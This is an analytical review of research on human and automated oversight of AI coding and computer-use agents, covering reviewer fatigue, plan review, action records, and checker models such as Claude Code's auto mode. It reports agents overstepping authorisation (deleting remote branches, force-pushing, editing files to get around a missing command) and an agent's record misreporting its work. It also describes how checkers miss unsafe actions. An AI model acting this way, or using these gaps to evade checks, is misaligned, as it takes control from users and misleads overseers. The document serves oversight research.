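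| A fresh reviewer is perfect, and reliability falls by 0.02 per review after C, down to 0.2 | Plant harmful actions at random points in sessions of fixed length, including the first few prompts |
| Rest restores reviewers fully or not at all | Test the same people again after breaks of different lengths |
| Every case is equally tiring | Randomly vary the length and difficulty of earlier prompts, then compare catch rates on the same planted action |
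| Each analyst can handle a fixed quota | Vary the number of prompts per shift and find where the catch rate starts to drop |

Researchers would also need to record refusals of safe actions. If each reviewer saw one planted action, the study would need about 100 reviewers at each of the two points in the session to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference if the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%. Planting several actions per reviewer would reduce that number, but it would also make harmful actions less rare.

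Too many planted actions could make reviewers look more careful than they normally are. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and showed students afterwards where the T was, the students got better at finding it in the ordinary displays. A further experiment suggested that students improved because targets seemed more common, and not because of the feedback alone.

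The same effect could be useful in everyday reviewing. Airports already project fictitious weapons into luggage scans to train screeners and monitor their performance, and Becker and colleagues suggest that such images may also help screeners find real ones. But when students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays, so planted file deletions might do little to help reviewers notice a leaked password. Planted examples may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that when Wolfe and colleagues added bursts of frequent targets, people found more of the rare ones but also raised more false alarms.

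## Interfaces for reviewing agents' plans, actions and records

Besides adding confidence flags to approval prompts, designers can let reviewers edit a plan before the agent starts, ask for approval only when an action is irreversible, or give reviewers a record of the work to check afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that tests of such designs should measure how well people detect and correct problems, how long they take, their mental load and how well they recover. Most tests so far cover only some of these measures, and several report little more than whether people liked the interface.

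### Four ways to supervise a computer-use agent

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise an agent as it used live websites through a computer's screen. They compared four strategies: prompts only before risky actions, confirmation of every action, supervised co-execution with a plan, and a structurally enriched view of the agent's work. The strategies differed in how people delegated work and how closely they stayed involved.

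Chen and colleagues measured how often the agent took problematic actions and how often people intervened successfully once such an action was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they didn't improve interventions to the same degree. No strategy scored best on all the subjective measures, and the clearest differences were in trust.

Reducing the number of harmful actions an agent attempts can prevent more harm than making reviewers more vigilant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts something harmful in 40% of tasks and the reviewer stops 30% of those attempts. Harm then occurs in 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, of tasks. If planning halves the attempts, harm falls to 14% even if the reviewer still stops only 30% of them. Without that drop in attempts, the reviewer would have to stop 65% of them to achieve the same reduction.

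A plan may keep an agent on track even if nobody reads it, so Chen's result doesn't show that people reviewed the plans well. Separating the effect of planning from the effect of review would take a group whose plans went ahead without review. The comparison of interventions is also hard to interpret. If planning removes the most obvious mistakes, those that remain are harder to spot, and people's success in stopping them could stay the same even if they were more attentive. On live websites, people using different strategies may also have faced different mistakes.

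In the qualitative part of the study, whether people intervened depended on whether they had the means to do so and could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement.

### Reviewing the plan first

In plan review, the user approves the agent's plan before it starts work instead of approving each step. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system of the same name that works this way. Its plan for finding the latest papers on computer use and listing them in a spreadsheet file has two steps. One agent searches the web for the papers, and another writes the file. The user can accept the plan, edit its steps or ask for a new one. If the system needs a different plan partway through, it asks for approval again.

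On three sets of test tasks, Magentic-UI's median plan had two steps. A plan that short is quick to read but leaves out much of what could go wrong. A step called "tidy the repository", for example, could easily include deleting remote branches. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nevertheless treated a coding agent's plan as an accurate guide to what the agent would do.

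The largest test of editable plans is *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), in which 248 people supervised an assistant through six everyday tasks, such as payments and travel bookings. The assistant used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents, but how people responded to its plans is still informative. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the assistant at each step of execution, some could do both and some neither.

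Every participant said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, an average of 13% distrusted the flawed plans and 13% distrusted the sound ones. If we count distrust as refusal, their sensitivity was zero. Two of the flawed plans often worked anyway, so trusting them was not always a mistake. But the third failed every time for these people, and only 11% to 20% of them distrusted it. Pilot testers had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier than the others, which should have made people warier.

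Editing the plans had mixed effects on how often the assistant completed the tasks correctly:

| Task | No involvement | Correct steps only | Edit plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan that put two transactions in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Sound plan that the assistant usually carried out well | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Sound plan, but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
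| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the first task, a few people split the overloaded step in two, which stopped the assistant from skipping a transaction. Editing made the sound plans worse on average. Researchers gave all three 5 out of 5 for quality before editing, and their average scores afterwards were between 4.3 and 4.8. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. People may assume that a plan needs changing because the interface prompts them to review it.

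Correcting individual steps helped most when the plan was sound but the assistant carried it out badly, as in the itinerary task. Even there, the success rate rose only from 6% to 23%. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who corrected steps reported more effort.

These results seem to conflict with Chen's, in which plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions. One explanation is that plan review reveals misunderstandings better than it reveals technical flaws. Many of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI edited its plans to add preferences that only they knew. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* worked on tasks the researchers had written, so they had few preferences to add and had to look for errors instead. This explanation would also fit the high rate at which Claude Code users reject plans.

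### Checking a record of the agent's steps

Many people would rather let an agent work in the background and check the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people can do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience of agents.

The first study used Magentic-UI's ordinary record, which lists the agent's actions and reasons with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

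In the failed pizza order, the agent recorded that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. An agent's record of its own work can contain the same mistakes as the work, so a reviewer needs evidence from another source. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends screenshots or short video replays for this purpose. It also suggests organising the agent's actions by goal instead of listing them in order.

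The second study tested three ways of summarising the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements for the answer followed by the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
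| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each summary came with its own tasks, so some of the differences may be due to the tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. This helps explain the flowchart's poor result, because a flowchart makes the process prominent while hiding how well the agent carried out each step. Grouping actions by goal could have the same weakness.

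On average, participants ranked Magentic-UI's full record last by preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record and highlighted the relevant evidence. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from a GPT-5 agent, four with the new design and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong.

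| | Ordinary record | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Catch rate | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| False refusal rate | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Counts calculated from the paper's percentages and averages show that people were slightly more accurate with the new design only because they rejected two fewer right answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers with or without it. With the new design, they caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster, but when they missed one, they were much more confident in their wrong judgment.

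The paper reports these differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) as 0.18 for accuracy, −0.65 for the time taken to reject a wrong answer, and 0.85 for confidence when accepting one. All three estimates are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The confidence interval for the time saving includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy.

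The green ticks may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still received a tick. Of the designs tested here, the ticks come closest to a confidence flag, because they show reviewers which parts of the work the agent recorded as correct. One participant said that a tick made the system seem "100% confident". High-confidence flags on approval prompts could have the same effect, although these participants were judging finished answers, not actions awaiting permission.

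Finished work can also contain errors that leave no sign in the record. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that passed the automatic checks in others, and had a defect that failed them in others. People readily found the faulty code when a check failed. When the checks passed, they often missed the defect while feeling very confident, even though many had done some checking themselves. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

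A visible failure also made people more careful afterwards, but this faded once the agent had produced correct work again. A low-confidence flag on a silent defect might work like a failed check and prompt a closer look, but the fading suggests that it would do little to make people check the unflagged actions that follow. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI, and one similarly said that they stopped examining the system's work after seeing it do well.

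### Guards, previews and undo

In addition to plans, Magentic-UI uses an action guard, which pauses some actions for the user's approval while the agent works. The developer classifies each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so it triggers a prompt, while scrolling never is, so it goes ahead without one. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model decides whether to ask the user.

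The 12 participants mostly liked the idea but disagreed about which actions should need their approval. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and four specifically wanted to be asked before payments. Three complained that the system made them approve plan changes they had requested themselves. The interface scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, though only 42% said they would like to use it often. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions participants refused. It appears to be the same study as Grunde-McLaughlin's first, since the tasks and several quotations match, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

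Magentic-UI also did better on a set of research questions when a language model helped it, completing 52% of tasks instead of 30%. The helper had a human-written plan for each task, and in 18% of tasks it supplied the final answer itself when Magentic-UI had produced none. The gain shows the value of a well-informed helper that is always available, not how well a busy person would catch mistakes.

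Four participants wanted a third choice besides approving or rejecting an action. Some products already offer one, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets people edit a tool call before it runs, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person who changes the inputs. A reviewer who notices a wrong file path can correct it instead of rejecting the action and waiting for the agent to try a variant, but the option to edit doesn't help reviewers notice such errors.

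Showing the effects of an action is more promising in that respect. In the earlier experiment with 80 volunteers, the interface that linked each action's consequence to the evidence had a much higher catch rate than a conventional prompt. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests going further with drafts, staged execution and dry runs, which report what a command would do without doing it. Before deleting old branches, an agent could list every branch that would disappear, including those on the remote server. A reviewer would recognise a colleague's branch more easily in that list than in the command, but a busy reviewer would probably skim a list of hundreds of names. No study here has measured how often people catch errors in a dry run.

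Undo reduces the harm from a mistake instead of the number of mistakes that people approve. The Singapore Consensus describes a Google Cloud proposal to bundle an agent's actions into chunks that someone can reverse as a unit. In a framework it also cites, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI argue that stopping an agent is not enough without a way to reverse what it has done. If missed mistakes do less harm, reviewers can reasonably approve more and read less. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time and the action can be reversed, which isn't true of sending an email or leaking a password. Four Magentic-UI users asked for a similar feature that would let them return to an earlier step, change it and continue from there, but their requests don't show how well people would use it.

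The designs differ widely in how much their tests reveal about catching errors.

| Design | When people review | What researchers measured | Catch rate measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four supervision strategies (Chen and colleagues) | Varies with the strategy | Problematic actions, interventions, trust | Yes, as successful interventions |
| Editable plans (*Plan-Then-Execute*) | Before and during the run | Trust, plan quality, outcomes, workload | Only indirectly, through trust |
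| Plans with an action guard (*Magentic-UI*) | Before and during the run | Usability and opinions | No |
| Consequences linked to evidence | Before each action | Refusals and time | Yes |
| Checklist linked to the record (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | After the run | Accuracy, time, confidence | Yes, for finished answers |
| Failed checks (Dissanayake and colleagues) | After the run | Defects found, behaviour, confidence | Yes, for defects in code |
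| Dry runs and undo | Before or after an action | Nothing yet with reviewers | No |

### Deliberate friction

Other proposals have not yet been tested with people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues want designers to add friction, meaning extra mental work at important moments. A reviewer might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?", or choose among several actions instead of accepting or rejecting one.

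Asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's proposal could help catch some of the mistakes that confidence flags miss. If a user had to list the branches they wanted deleted before seeing the agent's command, any remote branches the agent had added would stand out. But the user would be doing part of the work they had delegated.

The main objection is that people may reject the friction. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. They reply that satisfaction is a poor measure of oversight, because people also prefer fluent and agreeable output when it makes them less sceptical. That is a good reason not to judge friction by its popularity, but users who find the questions tiresome can often still switch to a mode that asks for nothing.

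The time this adds is easier to control. A question that takes ten seconds to answer would add 33 minutes a day if it came with each of 200 prompts, but only 40 seconds if it came with the 2% that carry the narrow flag from the earlier example. Repetition may still make the question less effective, because reviewers can answer a general question with the same few words every time. The security dialogs that held people's attention made them interact with the text that mattered.

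### Batches, breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also propose batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together. Related actions are easier to judge side by side, and one review replaces many interruptions. However, the reviewer sees the actions only after they have happened. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that asking after an irreversible action notifies people without giving them control. Batch review therefore suits edits in a separate copy of the code better than payments or messages.

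Other proposals concern working conditions. Organisations could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, or divide long-running work into shifts. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give a break or retraining to reviewers who miss one. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on reviewers noticing their own tiredness.

Rotating reviewers helps only to a limited extent if fresh reviewers also miss most problems, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions. A new reviewer also has to learn what the agent has been doing, and a developer working alone has no one to rotate with. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, so that friction keeps reviewers attentive while rotation limits fatigue. No experiment has yet shown how well the combination works.

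Mitchell and colleagues themselves raise a different objection to planted errors. Recording what each reviewer misses is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers might then learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones. The paper leaves this trade-off for further work.

Some critics would improve explanations and logs instead. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but reply that no interface can fully make up for long sessions or for a reviewer who lacks the skills to judge the work. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly criticizes current practice for often treating users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise agents effectively. Adding a confidence flag to a prompt would not change that, because a developer under pressure to deliver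 has the same reasons to click "yes" with or without one.

A more basic objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and requires the person to keep a plan in mind and authorise each step. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study the effects. The decline among Anthropic's testers gives no sign that people adapt within a session, but it can't show whether they adapt over months of use.

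### Agents that surface their uncertainty

The Singapore Consensus lists agents that report their uncertainty as one of the tools for overseeing long tasks. It also cites Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. Review would then depend more on the agent's uncertainty than it does with a flag, because that uncertainty would help determine whether a prompt appears at all. An overconfident agent would skip the prompt, and the person would have no chance to catch the mistake.

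The Consensus cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with approval requests, or to present harmful actions in harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who can influence what an agent writes might also make the agent sound certain. To address such weaknesses, the report proposes combining displays of the agent's uncertainty with plan review, flags on irreversible actions, and the ability to edit actions or redirect the agent partway through.

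An agent can also express uncertainty by asking a question. Magentic-UI's users appreciated clarifying questions and wanted more of them when a task was vague, and two preferred to receive several at once. In the incident where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent guessed which one, a flag reading "60% confident" would still have left the user to find out what was wrong. Asking "Which of these two jobs do you mean?" would have shown the user what the agent was unsure about and requested information that the user had and the agent lacked. The user also couldn't have answered with a reflexive "yes". The agent still has to recognise that it is guessing, and no study covered here has compared such questions with confidence flags.

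## Automatic checks in place of most approval prompts

In automatic screening, a program or second model decides which of an agent's actions to run, which to block and which to send to a person. Screening can use a risk signal that would tire a human reviewer, because a program can recheck hundreds of false alarms a day without habituating.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic screening, puts each action through a fixed series of steps. The harness first applies the user's own rules. It then lets through actions that only read or search, along with most edits to files inside the project. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can review them later through version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to a second model, the checker.

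In the repair of auth.ts described earlier, the agent's reads and edit would run immediately. Each `npm test` would go to the checker, unless the user had a narrow rule allowing that command. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

The checker works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the checker rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty kinds of behaviour to block, a few exceptions, and what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer route, so a wrongful block usually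 leads to a retry without interrupting anyone.

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's prose and the tool results. If an agent writes that it is certain a branch belongs to the user, that claim can't affect the checker's decision. Coding agents are so overconfident that leaving out their stated confidence probably loses little. When Anthropic included the agent's prose and the tool results, the checker did worse on overreaching actions. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

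Removing tool results deprives the checker of useful evidence. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the checker can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some context from sources other than the agent's account. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the checker whether there is any.

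### From a broad flag to a narrow one

Anthropic's first published evaluation shows what the second stage adds:

| Test actions | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees, wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions, missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage flags actions very broadly. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach. At these rates, the first stage would stop about 858 of those 10,000, and about 9 of the stopped actions would be overreaches, a predictive value of 1%. A person who received those 858 prompts would soon stop reading them. After the second stage, about 48 blocks remain and 8 of them are correct, which is still only one in six.

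The second stage makes the checker more lenient, but also better at distinguishing actions it should block from those it should approve. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the rates for employees' calls and overreaching actions, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. Response bias (c) moves from near zero to 0.85, which shows a clear leaning towards approval. These values are approximate because the two rates come from different sets of actions.

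The 17% is also uncertain. It comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a checker to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The agent that deleted remote branches had made much the same error about its permission, so a second model can share the error that makes an agent's confidence misleading. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks,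 but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

### What people added to the checker

In August 2026, Anthropic reported how the checker handled the dangerous commands it had planted in front of 1,053 paid testers. The checker blocked 937 of them, or 89%, compared with the testers' 143, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

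| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either were enough to stop a command, the two would have stopped 943 (800 + 137 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person to every decision would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

People were also less likely to catch the commands that the checker missed. They refused 5% of these (6 of 116), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the checker missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

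A more careful reviewer who caught half of the 116 misses would raise the combined catch rate to 94%. But the checker doesn't flag its misses, so the reviewer would have to read every command it allowed, which would bring back all the prompts that auto mode is meant to remove.

Anthropic gives no false refusal rate here for either the testers or the checker. The checker's rate of 0.4% in the earlier evaluation suggests that it rarely blocked acceptable actions, although Anthropic had changed it since then. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so they were easier to judge than an action that goes one step beyond a vague request.

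### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. It found harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

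These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. The overall rate is

harmful sessions ÷ all sessions = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

Anthropic doesn't report the share of sessions flagged in either mode. Suppose its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the result. This reversal occurs whenever auto mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, because the flagged auto mode sessions would then include many harmless ones.

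Users also chose their own mode, and people working on production systems, where there are more opportunities for serious harm, may prefer manual approval. But auto mode sessions may well contain more actions, so a per-action comparison could favour auto mode by more than the published figures do. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but without the number of sessions or the flagging rates, it is only suggestive evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

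### Ambiguous requests

Most of the evidence for auto mode comes from the company that sells it. *SteerBench-Work*, a benchmark published in August 2026, notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has released an open test set for its checker, so outside researchers have had to build their own. In 56 of the benchmark's 106 scenarios, the agent should go ahead, so a checker can't do well simply by refusing.

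The most critical results come from AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that leave the permitted scope unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports running them in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they might cover and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised in each request.

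Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted (81%), including all 51 unsafe edits to project files, which it doesn't check. The agent sometimes made such edits because it couldn't find the command for cancelling a job or removing a file, so it changed the project file that listed the job or file instead.

| | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
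| All actions | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| Only those the checker saw | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

In the second row, the checker blocked safe actions about as often as unsafe ones, so its sensitivity was roughly zero, which is worse than the 81% suggests. The pooled figures combine tasks with different results. On job cancellation, auto mode stopped 15 of 32 unsafe actions and only 6 of 57 safe ones. On branch deletion, it let 17 of 22 unsafe actions through, although Anthropic had given a vague request to "clean up old branches" as an example of what auto mode would stop.

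When the stakes were higher, the checker blocked more actions but was no better at telling unsafe ones from safe ones. Auto mode blocked 25% of unsafe actions when requests concerned production systems or other high-impact targets, up from 12% for low-impact ones, but its false refusal rate rose from 9% to 35%. Confidence labels had a similar effect on the students in Tatasciore's study, shifting their bias without changing their sensitivity. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm authorised high-stakes actions instead of blocking them.

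These rates don't contradict the 17% from Anthropic's own evaluation. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so their test measures the hardest cases and provides little evidence about ordinary work. A language model judged which actions were unsafe, and a person agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. The test may also have overstated the harm of the edits, because changing a local list of jobs doesn't usually cancel anything on a real cluster. Such edits would matter more in a project whose files control live infrastructure.

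Anthropic has since changed the checker's model and added rules, including one against commands on a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named. The checker still doesn't review most edits inside the project.

### Running the command before judging it

A checker that reads only the command `python3 setup.py` has the same difficulty as a person in telling what it will do. The approval system in *Shall We Approve?* avoids this by first running each command in a container with no network connection. Its checker then reads a report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the checker allows the command, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the container to its earlier state.

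The test used 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Information given to the checker | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
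| The same, with the effects observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it also led the checker to block most of the harmless counterparts. When the checker observed the effects, it could distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones.

Under auto mode, 62.7% of the same tasks ended in harm. The researchers used different models for the agent and the checker than Anthropic does, so this figure doesn't measure the product as shipped. They also built these tasks around harm that the command's text conceals. The gap was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks from another group, where harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode, 6.7% with observed effects and 19.7% with no approval.

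The system can run a command before checking it only if the command's effects stay inside the container. An email or a payment can't be rolled back, so the system has to block the connection and evaluate the attempt. The check took a median of 3.2 seconds, a delay that is much less of a problem for an agent than for a person waiting to answer a prompt.

### Predicting what a user would allow

Another approach is to predict a user's decisions from earlier ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. They then trained a predictor on each person's answers and those of people with similar preferences. The predictor gave a confidence level with each prediction.

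The predictor matched people's choices 85.1% of the time. Always predicting "share" would have been right 69% of the time. With no earlier decisions from a user, the predictor's accuracy was only 66.9%, but answers to one to four earlier queries raised it to 77.7%. Its false grants are more worrying than its overall accuracy, because it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused.

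Here, confidence determines whether a prompt appears. When the system acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered just 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong, and leave 741 for the user. Deciding all 1,000 would remove every prompt but would produce about 149 errors. The high threshold makes the system safer, but someone who had been answering 200 prompts a day would still answer about 148.

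The predictor also learns people's mistakes. In some scenarios, the assistant asked for data the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed the data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system trained on a tired reviewer's clicks could similarly learn to approve the kinds of requests the reviewer had stopped reading. The study avoided fatigue by asking each participant only 20 permission questions, all about hypothetical situations. It also left out answers such as "yes, but ask me next time", so the accuracy figures don't cover the cases where people most wanted to keep control.

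### Current defaults

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions started interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law and for people who have saved Manual mode as their preference. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

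Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on containment. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that normally limits the agent to the current workspace and has no network access. Codex asks for approval when it needs to go beyond these limits. According to OpenAI, in May 2026 the user answered these requests by default, but a reviewing agent called Auto-review could answer them instead.

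| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setting | Default in interactive sessions (November 2026) | Optional (May 2026) |
| Runs without a check | Reading, searching and most edits inside the project | Most actions that stay inside the sandbox |
| Goes to the checker | Most shell commands, network requests and outside services | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
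| After repeated refusals | Returns to manual prompts | Stops the run |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The remaining 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found another way forward after 4 of the refusals and asked the user about the other 3.

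Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, but this is a weak test of wrongful refusals because people approve so many requests without reading them. Auto-review does not check harmful actions inside the workspace, so 90.3% is not the share of all harmful actions that Codex would stop. Both companies have tested their checkers against deliberate attacks, some of which succeeded, and neither presents its checker as a guarantee.

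### What still reaches a person

In auto mode, a blocked action doesn't normally prompt the user. But if the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

If wrongful blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three in a row would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. In practice, the agent is probably retrying variants of one disputed action. The user then has to decide one hard question in a session they may not have followed for hours. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the checker lacks information about the user's systems. If so, most of these prompts concern acceptable actions, and users may learn to approve them automatically even though the prompts are rare.

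Users can also approve a blocked action in conversation, which takes more thought than clicking "yes". They have to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "you can force-push" isn't enough. This requirement resembles the security dialogs that made people retype the decisive text. But users can avoid it by approving the action from a list of recently blocked ones.

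Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. Such a question could have prevented the "cancel my job" incident.

Some users keep certain decisions for themselves. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies. One engineer runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode but reads each code review before it goes to a colleague. Another checks every tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. A third set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, but the engineers' choices match its own advice to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

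In each case, the engineer decided in advance which work to review, based on the damage a mistake could do, so the choice doesn't depend on the agent's or the checker's confidence. This approach also keeps the number of reviews low if high-stakes work is a small part of the day. Someone who works on production systems all day would again be answering one prompt after another.
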